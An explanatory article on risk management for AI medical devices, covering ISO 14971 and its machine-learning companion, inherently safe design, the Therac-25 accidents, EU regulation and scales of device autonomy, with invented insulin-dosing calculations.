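# Inherent safety by design in AI medical devices: advisory roles, confirmation steps, input rejection and safer models

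## How risk is defined and controlled in AI medical devices

An AI medical device is a medical device whose output depends on a model trained on data. The model may be part of a physical machine such as a scanner, or the whole product may be software running on a hospital server or a phone. Most of these devices work with images. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counted 1,614 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list as of September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology.

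Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 FDA authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use, though its share had recently declined. This software measures something in a scan, such as the volume of a heart chamber. Other devices prioritise scans for review, for example by searching head scans for signs of bleeding and moving suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. Still others propose treatment, such as a drug dose or a radiotherapy plan.

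Training data are the examples from which a machine learning model learns its patterns. Test data are separate examples the developer uses to check the model's performance. Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the decision threshold is the score at which the device flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.

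Lowering the threshold at which the software flags a scan raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. In an invented example, 1,000 head scans include 50 with bleeding. At one threshold, the software correctly flags 45 of the 50 bleeds (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clear scans (90% specificity). At a lower threshold, it flags 48 bleeds (96% sensitivity) and 190 clear scans (80% specificity). Three more patients get prompt attention, and radiologists deal with 95 more false alarms. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed bleed does compared with a false alarm, which accuracy figures don't measure.

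### From hazard to harm

Device makers describe harm using the terms of ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. The first edition appeared in 2000 and the current, third edition in December 2019. The European Union lists it as a harmonised standard under its device regulations. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) gives the standard's definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which someone or something is exposed to a hazard.

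In an electrical device, the hazard might be a high-voltage part, the hazardous situation a missing cover that lets a nurse touch it, and the harm a burn. With the head-scan software, the hazard is a scan showing a bleed that the software fails to flag. The hazardous situation is the patient waiting far down the queue, and the harm is the brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

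Risk, in this vocabulary, is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability often splits into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The split is optional, but it separates what the device does from what happens to the patient afterwards. Van Vroonhoven points out that one hazardous situation can lead to several harms of different severity, and that the analyst should estimate the risk of each separately. The most severe harm isn't always the largest risk, because a milder one may be far more frequent.

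Software fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it has no physical hazards such as sharp edges or voltage. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, addressed this problem in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (January 2025). According to the paper, the hazards specific to software are mainly hazards of information, meaning outputs that are wrong, late or missing. The harm may be direct, as when software controls the delivery of a substance to a patient, or indirect, as when a poor output makes someone else's decision worse.

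It is also unclear which link in the chain of events leading to harm should be called the "hazard". The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, gives the example of a software bug that causes a program to display the wrong medication, which then harms a patient. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all meet the definition of a potential source of harm. One option is to use "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation, here the wrong medication. IMDRF places the hazard one step earlier, at the erroneous information. The earlier placement is probably more useful for AI devices because it distinguishes a wrong output from a wrong treatment, and a clinician may intervene between the two.

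Probability is harder still, and IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to quantify the chance that software will fail. It suggests setting that chance to 1, which means assuming the failure will happen, and estimating the rest of the chain where possible. Makers of AI devices are in a somewhat better position, since running a model on test data yields an error rate. But that rate applies to a new hospital only to the extent that its patients, equipment and records resemble those in the test data.

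### The three kinds of risk control

Before development gets far, the manufacturer writes down criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Many companies use a chart with severity along one side and probability along the other, though van Vroonhoven warns that a chart by itself does not amount to criteria. If an estimated risk falls outside them, the manufacturer must reduce it. ISO 14971 has three kinds of risk control for this purpose, in order of priority:

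1. **Inherently safe design and manufacture.** The designer removes the hazard or makes it smaller. A device that nobody can physically reuse can't pass an infection from one patient to the next.
2. **Protective measures.** The hazard remains, and a safeguard stands between it and the patient or lessens the injury. Covers over live parts, lead screens against radiation and alarms belong here.
3. **Information for safety.** The manufacturer tells users what to do or avoid, through warnings, instructions and training.

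The manufacturer moves down the list only when the option above is impossible or doesn't reduce the risk enough, broadly because each lower option depends more on something or someone working properly at the time. One device usually combines all three.

The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. The manufacturer estimates it, compares it with the criteria and checks that the controls haven't created new risks. If the residual risk is still too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding a vulnerable group of patients) or abandon the device. Finally, the manufacturer evaluates all the residual risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one.

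*Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the US edition of the standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, states that using a device involves a degree of risk even after its maker has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The manufacturer has to disclose the significant residual risks to users. This disclosure describes dangers that remain and is separate from information for safety, which gives users instructions for avoiding a danger.

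### Guidance for machine learning

ISO 14971 applies to all types of medical device, so it contains little about how trained models go wrong. AAMI and its British counterpart, BSI, examined that question in a joint 2020 white paper and concluded that machine-learning devices differ from traditional rule-based ones in three ways: they learn from data, they can act with less clinical oversight, and even well-trained clinicians may struggle to understand the reasons for their outputs.

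Some failures are hard to foresee because the system learns from data. BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) recounts a well-known case of an image classifier built to distinguish wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow instead of the animal. A medical model can likewise rely on an incidental feature of its training images, and it will look accurate as long as the test images share that feature.

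The white paper called for guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI, and AAMI produced a first version in 2022 as a consensus report. The FDA recognised it, and according to AAMI (2023) it was the first AI-related guidance to receive that level of recognition from the agency. In 2023 AAMI and BSI reissued substantially the same text, in the United States as AAMI TIR34971:2023 (a "technical information report") and in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971:2023. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) says the aim from the outset was to make the guide the basis of an international document. National bodies voted on a final draft between August and November 2025, and ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 in June 2026.

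The new technical specification leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged and adds material specific to machine learning, clause by clause. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, rates a 15-row table as the specification's most valuable part. The table traces hazards such as poor data quality, bias and users' excessive trust through to hazardous situations, harms and possible controls, in considerably more detail than the equivalent table in TIR34971. The specification also has an annex on levels of autonomy, a list of questions for finding hazards, and fuller guidance on what happens after launch. This guidance distinguishes between improving the concept of a device, retraining its model and letting the model learn continuously, because each has different consequences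 for risk.

The post-launch material may require the most new work. Where monitoring performance matters for safety, the risk management plan should now specify what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version and how often to check for drift, meaning a change in the model's performance as patients or practice change. The final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated for the vote, also stresses setting acceptance criteria at the start of development and keeping training and test data separate.

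NSF also has reservations about the specification, which names many concerns but seldom says how to measure them. Manufacturers have to find methods elsewhere. For example, the specification lists the size of the test sample and the threshold for detecting drift as concerns but develops neither.

A larger gap concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as text or images. BSI states in its catalogue entry that the specification does not apply to devices that use generative AI, including large language models. NSF calls this exclusion conceptually leaky. Language models are machine-learning models trained on data, so they meet the specification's own definition of what it covers. Hybrid products are also hard to classify. A language model that may answer only "urgent" or "not urgent" behaves much like an ordinary classifier, and some image-cleaning software uses generative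 methods. Makers of such devices must decide for themselves whether the specification applies and justify the decision in their risk files.

Leaving out generative devices is sensible because, according to NSF, the guidance assumes a model with a limited set of possible outputs, a correct answer to compare them with and acceptance criteria that a developer can test. A generative device may take open-ended questions, perform several subtasks and vary its outputs, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains, and changes to its prompts or underlying model can alter its behaviour after launch. Sensitivity is straightforward to calculate when the output is "bleed" or "no bleed", but for a free conversation about chest pain, someone must first decide what counts as a miss. ISO 14971 still applies to generative devices, so their makers can follow its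 general process but lack the specialised guidance.

Regulators haven't filled the gap yet. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with ideas for assessing their risk, testing their competence before sale and monitoring them afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no current expectations. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments.

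Sources disagree on whether a device using generative AI is already on the US market. The California company UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Mesko wrote that the FDA had authorised no device using generative AI as of September 2026, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used it in a regulated way.

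The product's design probably explains the disagreement. UpDoc helps patients adjust their insulin under a plan set by their clinician. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies the product as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025. Whether it counts as a generative AI device depends on how much importance is given to the conversation.

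### A hypothetical insulin adviser

Insulin dosing also makes a good worked example because the danger is easy to state and to count. In this hypothetical case, software recommends insulin doses for adults on hospital wards. Its model, trained on the records of earlier patients, uses blood glucose, weight, kidney function and earlier doses as inputs. Heavier patients tend to need more insulin, failing kidneys clear it more slowly, and an earlier dose may still be working when the next one is due. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which in severe cases leads to confusion, seizures, coma or death.

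In ISO 14971 terms, the hazard is a dangerously high dose recommendation, the hazardous situation is a patient receiving that dose, and the harm is severe low blood sugar. All figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Recommendations per month | 10,000 |
| Share that are dangerous overdoses | 0.5% (50 recommendations) |
| Share of those overdoses that staff give | 100% (50 doses) |
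| Share of given overdoses that cause severe low blood sugar | 20% |
| Patients harmed per month | 10 |

Here P1 is 0.5% × 100% = 0.5% and P2 is 20%, so P is 0.1%, or one harmed patient for every 1,000 recommendations, assuming that each of the 50 overdoses goes to a different patient. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, to five patients a month. This happens if the model makes half as many dangerous errors, if staff stop half of the overdoses, or if half of the patients who would have deteriorated get treatment in time.

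The baseline deliberately assumes that no nurse or pharmacist catches any errors. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating a device's risk without a control that is a permanent part of its design, because the device will never exist without that control. IMDRF, however, wants regulators and manufacturers to categorize software by risk before considering any controls. The baseline is useful for comparison because without it nobody can tell how many of the ten injuries a given measure prevents.

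It also depends heavily on the 0.5% error rate. A manufacturer with no trustworthy error rate could follow IMDRF's suggestion and assume that every recommendation is a dangerous overdose. The same calculation then gives 10,000 × 20% = 2,000 patients harmed a month. That figure is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how much of the apparent safety comes from confidence in the model's accuracy.

The count of ten also leaves out other harms. Doses that are too small let blood sugar climb, and milder episodes of low blood sugar would be more common than severe ones. A full analysis would treat each of these as a separate risk. The count also doesn't reflect severity, since a patient who dies adds one to the total, the same as a patient who recovers within an hour of receiving intravenous glucose.

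## What makes a safety measure inherent

Inherently safe design began in chemical engineering. In June 1974 a temporary pipe ruptured at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and released a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The cloud exploded and killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew a lesson from the disaster in a 1978 paper called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Chemical plants of the time held large stocks of dangerous material and relied on pipes, valves and procedures to contain it. Kletz wanted engineers to ask first whether a plant needed so much of it.

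Later writers usually reduce the approach to four techniques, which Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates with examples from industry:

- Minimise the amount of dangerous material. A European company that had stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, switched to making it on demand and feeding it straight into the next process.
- Substitute something less dangerous. Water-based paint doesn't have the fire hazard of solvent-based paint.
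- Moderate the conditions. At one plant, replacing pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water shortened the reach of a hazardous cloud by a factor of up to 10.
- Simplify the equipment so that people make fewer mistakes. A railway pioneer asked for simpler locomotive controls on these grounds in 1828.

Hendershot also divides safeguards more finely than ISO 14971 does, into inherent, passive, active and procedural. For the hazard of a lawn mower's blade, a string trimmer is an inherent safeguard because it has no blade. A mower's metal deck is passive because it protects people just by covering the blade. A dead-man switch is active because it has to detect that the operator has let go of the handle and then disengage the blade. Safety shoes are procedural because they depend on the operator putting them on. Hendershot considers this order to run usually, but not always, from most to least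 reliable. ISO 14971 would count both the deck and the switch as protective measures. Most protective measures in an AI device resemble the switch, since software has to recognise a dangerous output before it can stop it.

A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based paint is less of a fire hazard than solvent-based paint, but microorganisms can grow in it, so the manufacturer has to add a biocide to kill them.

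### Adapting the idea to machine learning

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) describes inherently safe design as excluding a hazard rather than enclosing it or coping with it in some other way. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, matched each category to techniques for building and using trained models.

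| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filling an airship with something other than hydrogen | Using models that people can interpret; leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Building a bridge to carry twice its maximum expected load | Choosing a model for the worst plausible conditions as well as the average |
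| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Declining to predict, after which a person takes the case |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Interfaces that guide the people setting up a model; open code and data |

Varshney starts by noting that standard training minimises average error on the training data. That is enough when the stakes are low and the data plentiful, as when a website chooses which news story to show first. But a diagnostic model may be used on only a handful of patients, who may differ from those in its training data, and a single error can injure someone. Safety therefore requires reducing both the known risk and the uncertainty about what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions.

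Safety reserves show how a developer can build that uncertainty into the choice of model. Let θ stand for something unknown, such as the mix of patients at the next hospital. R(h, θ) is the expected loss from model h with that mix, and R\*(θ) is the expected loss from the best model the developer could have chosen knowing θ. The developer picks the model with the smallest value of

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

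or does the same with the difference between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best achievable error rate is 2% at an ordinary hospital and 5% at one with sicker patients. Model A has error rates of 2% and 12%, and model B has 4% and 6%. Model A's worst ratio is 12/5 = 2.4 and model B's is 4/2 = 2. The rule selects B, although A does better at the ordinary hospital.

Varshney classes handing difficult cases to a person as safe fail, not inherently safe design. With a "reject option", the model flags that it can't give a reliable prediction, and a person typically examines the case. This doesn't make the model any better at that case, so safety depends on the software detecting the difficulty and the person getting the answer right. Detection is unreliable because the usual trigger is a score close to the boundary between two answers. For a rare combination of features, the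 training data may contain no similar examples, and distance from the boundary is then a poor guide to whether the prediction is reliable. Varshney would send all cases with such rare combinations to a person.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of 300 papers, makes a similar distinction. It puts inherently safe models in one group and methods for detecting errors during use, such as uncertainty estimates and the detection of unusual inputs, in another.

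Varshney's account of inherent safety is more debatable. An interpretable model may let a developer notice that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the snow behind the wolves in BSI and AAMI's example, but the hazard shrinks only when the developer removes that feature. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) does exclude explanations generated afterwards for an opaque model from inherent safety, because they aren't the rule the model used to make its prediction.

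### Why design ranks above safeguards and warnings

The argument for the ranking starts from the premise that harm requires a hazard. If a device can't produce a dangerous output, nobody has to catch one. This premise is strongest where a designer can eliminate the hazard entirely, as when a chemical plant stops storing phosgene. Makers of AI devices can seldom do that, because almost any model that calculates doses will sometimes get them wrong, but they can usually reduce the hazard.

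A safeguard, by contrast, has to detect the danger, respond quickly enough and still be in service years after installation. It may also fail for the same reason as the thing it guards. If an alarm and a dosing model read the same faulty glucose value, the alarm will stay silent when the model recommends an overdose.

Warnings and training also depend on people's memory and attention. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) ranks them lowest because users have to remember the information or look it up, the label may not be at hand, and knowledge from training fades. The agency still wants manufacturers to provide them unless a design change makes the error impossible.

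Another reason to prefer removing a hazard is that risk calculations can be wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose plans show that a ship is almost certain not to sink, and an analyst who calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson would fit the lifeboats anyway, in case the calculation is wrong. Removing a hazard similarly works even if everyone has misjudged how often the safeguards fail. The same uncertainty is also a reason to keep safeguards when a design looks safe. People believed the *Titanic* was unsinkable because of its watertight compartments, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

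Finally, removing one hazard must not create another that is just as bad. Early car air bags sometimes killed or seriously injured small passengers in minor collisions, and one response was to let people disarm them. Hendershot classifies disarming as an inherent measure because it eliminated the danger from the air bag, although it left people less protected in a serious crash.

These premises support an order in which to look for controls, but they don't show that every design change is safer than every safeguard. In the hypothetical insulin adviser, a model that makes half as many dangerous errors reduces the harm from 10 patients a month to five. An independent interlock that blocks 95% of the 50 monthly overdoses would let through 2.5 a month and harm one patient every two months, so it is a much better choice while it works. If an update disables the interlock without anyone noticing,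 the harm returns to 10 patients a month with the original model but stays at five with the better one. With the better model and a working interlock, one patient would be harmed every four months.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known test of these ideas in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 of these machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

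The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it made by firing the electron beam at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the high-current beam without the filter.

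The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In the last of the six accidents, the fault lay in a counter that determined whether the program checked the turntable's position. The program was meant to check whenever the counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th pass the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong position.

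A different software error in the Therac-25 caused two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The error injured nobody on the Therac-20, and AECL learned that the machine had the bug only after the Therac-25 accidents. The two machines differed in other ways too, but such close comparisons are rare in accident records.

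The Therac-20 shows that a safeguard independent of the software can contain a software error. The comparison doesn't directly support putting inherently safe design first, because the interlocks were protective measures and both machines had the same dangerous beam. Leveson and Turner describe a misplaced turntable as the basic hazard of machines with two modes. Single-mode machines would have removed that hazard, but hospitals would have needed one for each mode.

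The accidents show how little protection warnings can give. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified to becoming insensitive to them. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the operator pressed it repeatedly because the display showed that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

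AECL's calculations were also unreliable. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. After the Hamilton accident, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified the switch system and claimed safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. An outside consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position, but AECL didn't fit one at the time, and four more overdoses followed. In 1987 the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added the sensor, along with a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation.

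The Therac-25's faults were programming errors, not errors of a trained model, and AECL could correct them once it found them. The maker of an AI device knows from the start that no patch will remove every error, so an independent safeguard is more necessary. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software three decades later. She called it unrealistic to expect operators to detect errors, especially when the machine gives them no way to do so.

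### The ranking in European law

European Union law requires this ranking. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sets the same order of priority as ISO 14971. Manufacturers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture before they turn to protective measures or safety information. The transition period for devices certified under the older directives runs to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, according to *Medizin-KI*, an article in the German online magazine digital-magazin.de.

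Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets almost the same order for high-risk AI systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control the rest, and finally give the organisations using the system information and, where appropriate, training.

This article doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), delayed the date for AI medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules cover devices that are AI systems, or use one as a safety component, and that must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026).

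Article 9 may never add much for these manufacturers. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where the AI Act's requirements give way because the MDR already provides equal or better protection. Article 9's ranking looks like an obvious candidate because it is so similar to the MDR's. The MDR may also change, since the Commission proposed amendments in December 2025 that Mondaq describes as before the Parliament and Council. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the German testing organisations' association, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

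### A test for classifying measures

Neither law defines safe design, and a manufacturer could apply the phrase to almost any feature, including an alarm, since all features are designed. Under a stricter test, a measure is inherent if it would still reduce the hazard when every safeguard and every user failed. Failure here means that safeguards let through what they should stop and users accept whatever the device presents.

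The result depends on the details of each measure. The examples below use the hypothetical insulin adviser and the head-scan software.

| Measure | Inherent version | Protective version |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the model to advice | The insulin software has no connection to a pump, so it can't start an infusion by itself. | The software prepares an order on the pump, which waits for a nurse to approve it. |
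| Requiring confirmation | The software can't express a dose above 20 units. A clinician who wants a larger one works it out and orders it separately. | The software recommends a dose above 20 units and waits for a pharmacist to approve it. |
| Rejecting inputs | The head-scan software runs only inside one model of scanner, so scans from other equipment can't reach it. | The software accepts files from any scanner and refuses those that look unlike its training images. |
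| Choosing a safer model | The manufacturer switches to a model that makes fewer dangerous errors. | A second model checks the first and blocks suspicious outputs. |

Disconnecting the software from the pump is an inherent safety measure against the software acting by itself, but not against bad advice. If nurses accept every recommendation, patients still receive the recommended overdoses, so human review is a protective measure against that hazard. Its effectiveness depends on how often reviewers catch errors, which only evidence from real use can establish.

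Confirmation is the hardest of the four measures to make inherent. Strictly speaking, a confirmation step always fails the test, because it relies on a person's approval or an independent measurement, and the test assumes that both have failed. The inherent version in the table never produces the dangerous output, so it needs no confirmation.

How the software enforces the 20-unit limit also matters. If the model can calculate a dose of 200 units and a separate piece of code reduces it to 20, that code is a safeguard and could fail. If the model can only choose from a list of doses that ends at 20, there is no larger dose to intercept. A syringe that holds only 20 units would physically limit each injection to that amount.

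The inherent version of input rejection makes the software unable to accept scans from the wrong machine, just as a connector can be shaped to fit only the right socket, which is the first example of inherent safety in the FDA's 2016 guidance. The protective version checks each scan as it arrives and can misclassify it. However, the inherent version doesn't block other unsuitable inputs, such as a child's scan from the right machine when the manufacturer designed the software for adults.

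Whether a more accurate model counts as inherently safer depends on what makes a hazard "smaller". In Kletz's terms, improving accuracy is like fitting better pipes to a tank that holds as much cyclohexane as before. Leaks become rarer, but the worst possible leak is just as bad. Similarly, a dosing model that errs half as often may still recommend a fatal dose. IMDRF's definition, however, treats each erroneous output as a hazard. The more accurate model is inherently safer under that definition because it produces fewer errors, so fewer overdoses reach patients even when nobody catches any. A limit on the dose also counts as inherently safer in Kletz's terms, because it reduces the worst harm a single recommendation can cause.

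### When automation is the safer design

The FDA's 2016 guidance complicates the view that limiting a model to advice is inherently safe. Its examples of inherent safety include automating tasks that users tend to get wrong and eliminating an interaction that could lead to a mistake. It places interlocks and warning screens in the second tier. By this classification, connecting the insulin adviser directly to a pump could count as inherent safety, while asking a nurse to confirm the dose would add an interaction.

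Much of the disagreement arises because the guidance is about errors people make when using a device. A nurse who copies a recommended dose into a pump by hand might enter 50 units instead of 5. Sending the dose directly to the pump removes that hazard, but it also removes the nurse's chance to catch an error the model made in the recommendation.

A simple calculation shows when each arrangement is safer. Let e be the share of recommendations that are dangerous overdoses, c the share of those that staff catch, and t the share of recommendations that become dangerous overdoses through copying errors. Assume that copying errors affect only recommendations that were safe, and that nobody catches them. The share of recommendations that end in an overdose is then

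with a direct connection: e

with copying by hand: e(1 − c) + t

Copying by hand is safer only if ec is greater than t, meaning that staff catch more overdoses than they introduce. With e at 0.5%, as before, and an invented t of 0.2%, staff would have to catch more than 40% of the model's dangerous errors. If they caught none, copying by hand would lead to 70 overdoses a month instead of 50 and harm 14 patients instead of 10.

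Removing a manual task can also remove a check that depended on it, as happened with the Therac-25. Operators originally set some treatment values at the machine and typed them again at a console, and the computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the values across by pressing the return key. The change resembles the FDA's example of inherent safety because it removed tedious, error-prone retyping, but it left the computer comparing the values with copies of themselves. According to Leveson and Turner, the change contributed to several of the accidents.

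A manufacturer can often avoid the choice by separating the decision from the transfer of data. In the insulin example, a nurse could review the recommendation and the software could then send the approved dose to the pump, which removes the copying errors and keeps the review. If nurses caught 40% of the dangerous recommendations, 30 overdoses a month would reach patients and six people would be harmed, compared with 10 under either copying by hand or a direct connection without review. The electronic transfer is inherently safe design with respect to copying errors, and the nurse's review is a protective measure against the model's errors.

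## Advisory and autonomous functions

The output of an advisory function reaches the patient only through a person's decision. For example, a dosing function is advisory if a nurse must approve an insulin dose before the software sends it to the pump. The output of an autonomous function takes effect, or stands as the clinical finding, without a person reviewing that case. A rough test is what would happen if the staff did nothing. If the pump would still deliver the dose, the function is autonomous.

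Both terms apply to functions, not to whole products. The head-scan software might leave every diagnosis to a radiologist but automatically select which scan the radiologist opens first.

### Dividing the work between people and software

Software can take over some parts of a clinical task and leave others to people. The table shows how three versions of the hypothetical insulin adviser divide the work.

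| Task | Advice on a screen | Pump with a nurse watching | Pump with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering glucose readings | Nurse | Sensor | Sensor |
| Interpreting them | Software | Software | Software |
| Deciding the dose | Nurse, after seeing the recommendation | Software | Software |
| Giving the dose | Nurse | Pump | Pump |
| Intervening in time | Nurse, before the dose starts | Nurse, if quick enough | Nobody |

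The second and third versions have the same software and hardware. They differ only in whether a nurse is free to watch, which depends more on the hospital's staffing than on the manufacturer's design.

Products don't always fit one column. UpDoc, the insulin app with a conversational language model, gives instructions directly to patients at home. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The software works out each instruction from the patient's readings. The function is advisory by the definition above because the patient still has to inject the insulin. But the clinician decides once, in advance, for a long series of doses, and no clinician has to review an individual instruction before the patient follows it.

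### The main scales

The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2017 technical report on autonomy in medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, divides a clinical function into four activities: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. ISO's draft machine-learning specification cites the report when describing devices that generate treatment options, select the best one and carry it out.

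By this breakdown, the on-screen insulin adviser leaves only execution to the nurse, because it reads the patient's record, generates possible doses and selects one. If it displayed three reasonable doses with the reasons for each, the nurse would make the selection as well. A designer can use the breakdown to identify which activity to hand back, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

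Annex D of ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 uses the same breakdown alongside a six-level scale. According to NSF, the scale runs from Level 0 (manual support) to Level 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning). The on-screen adviser falls somewhere between these levels. Level 5 combines acting without a person and learning during use, but a device can do either without the other. A pump controller that acts alone can overdose a patient just as quickly whether or not its model keeps learning. An adviser that retrains itself every night never acts alone, but nurses' sense of when to trust it may become outdated.

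IMDRF separates the two properties, describing who controls changes to the software apart from who controls its outputs. For the outputs, its 2025 paper has four degrees of autonomy:

- Non-autonomous outputs help a user who is making a decision.
- Supervised outputs take effect without approval, while a user watches and can step in or stop the device.
- Conditionally autonomous outputs take effect alone only in certain cases, as when software reports normal chest X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist.
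- Autonomous outputs affect the next clinical step with no user involved, as in some retinal screening for diabetic eye disease.

Supervised outputs take effect before anyone approves them, so they are autonomous under the stricter two-way definition, no matter how attentive the supervisor is.

An older IMDRF framework, from 2014, grades software by how its information is used. The information may be used to inform clinical management (by listing treatment options, for example), to drive it (by guiding the next test or treatment), or to treat or diagnose. The framework combines this use with the patient's condition (non-serious, serious or critical) to give four categories. The on-screen adviser drives management, so it falls in category II for a serious condition and III for a critical one. Connecting it to the pump would make it software that treats, which would raise it by one category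 in both cases. The framework measures the importance of the information more than the autonomy of the software, since software can "diagnose" in this sense even if a doctor reviews every result.

The most recent proposal, in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has two axes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the first as the activity, which may be non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with supervision by a health professional, or fully autonomous. It describes the second as the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

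Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for strep throat is as autonomous as software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, but MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks their risks may differ. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a regulatory consultancy, reports that suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the FDA's grid, while telling someone how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies information.

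Lenz compares the axes to the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, with activity corresponding to the probability of harm and consequence to its severity. The comparison is only partly right, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose an autonomous pump controller chooses a dangerous overdose in 0.01% of cases, while an advisory system recommends one in 0.5% of cases and nurses catch half of these errors. Patients then receive overdoses in 0.01% of cases with the controller and 0.25% with the advisory system, even though the controller ranks higher for activity.

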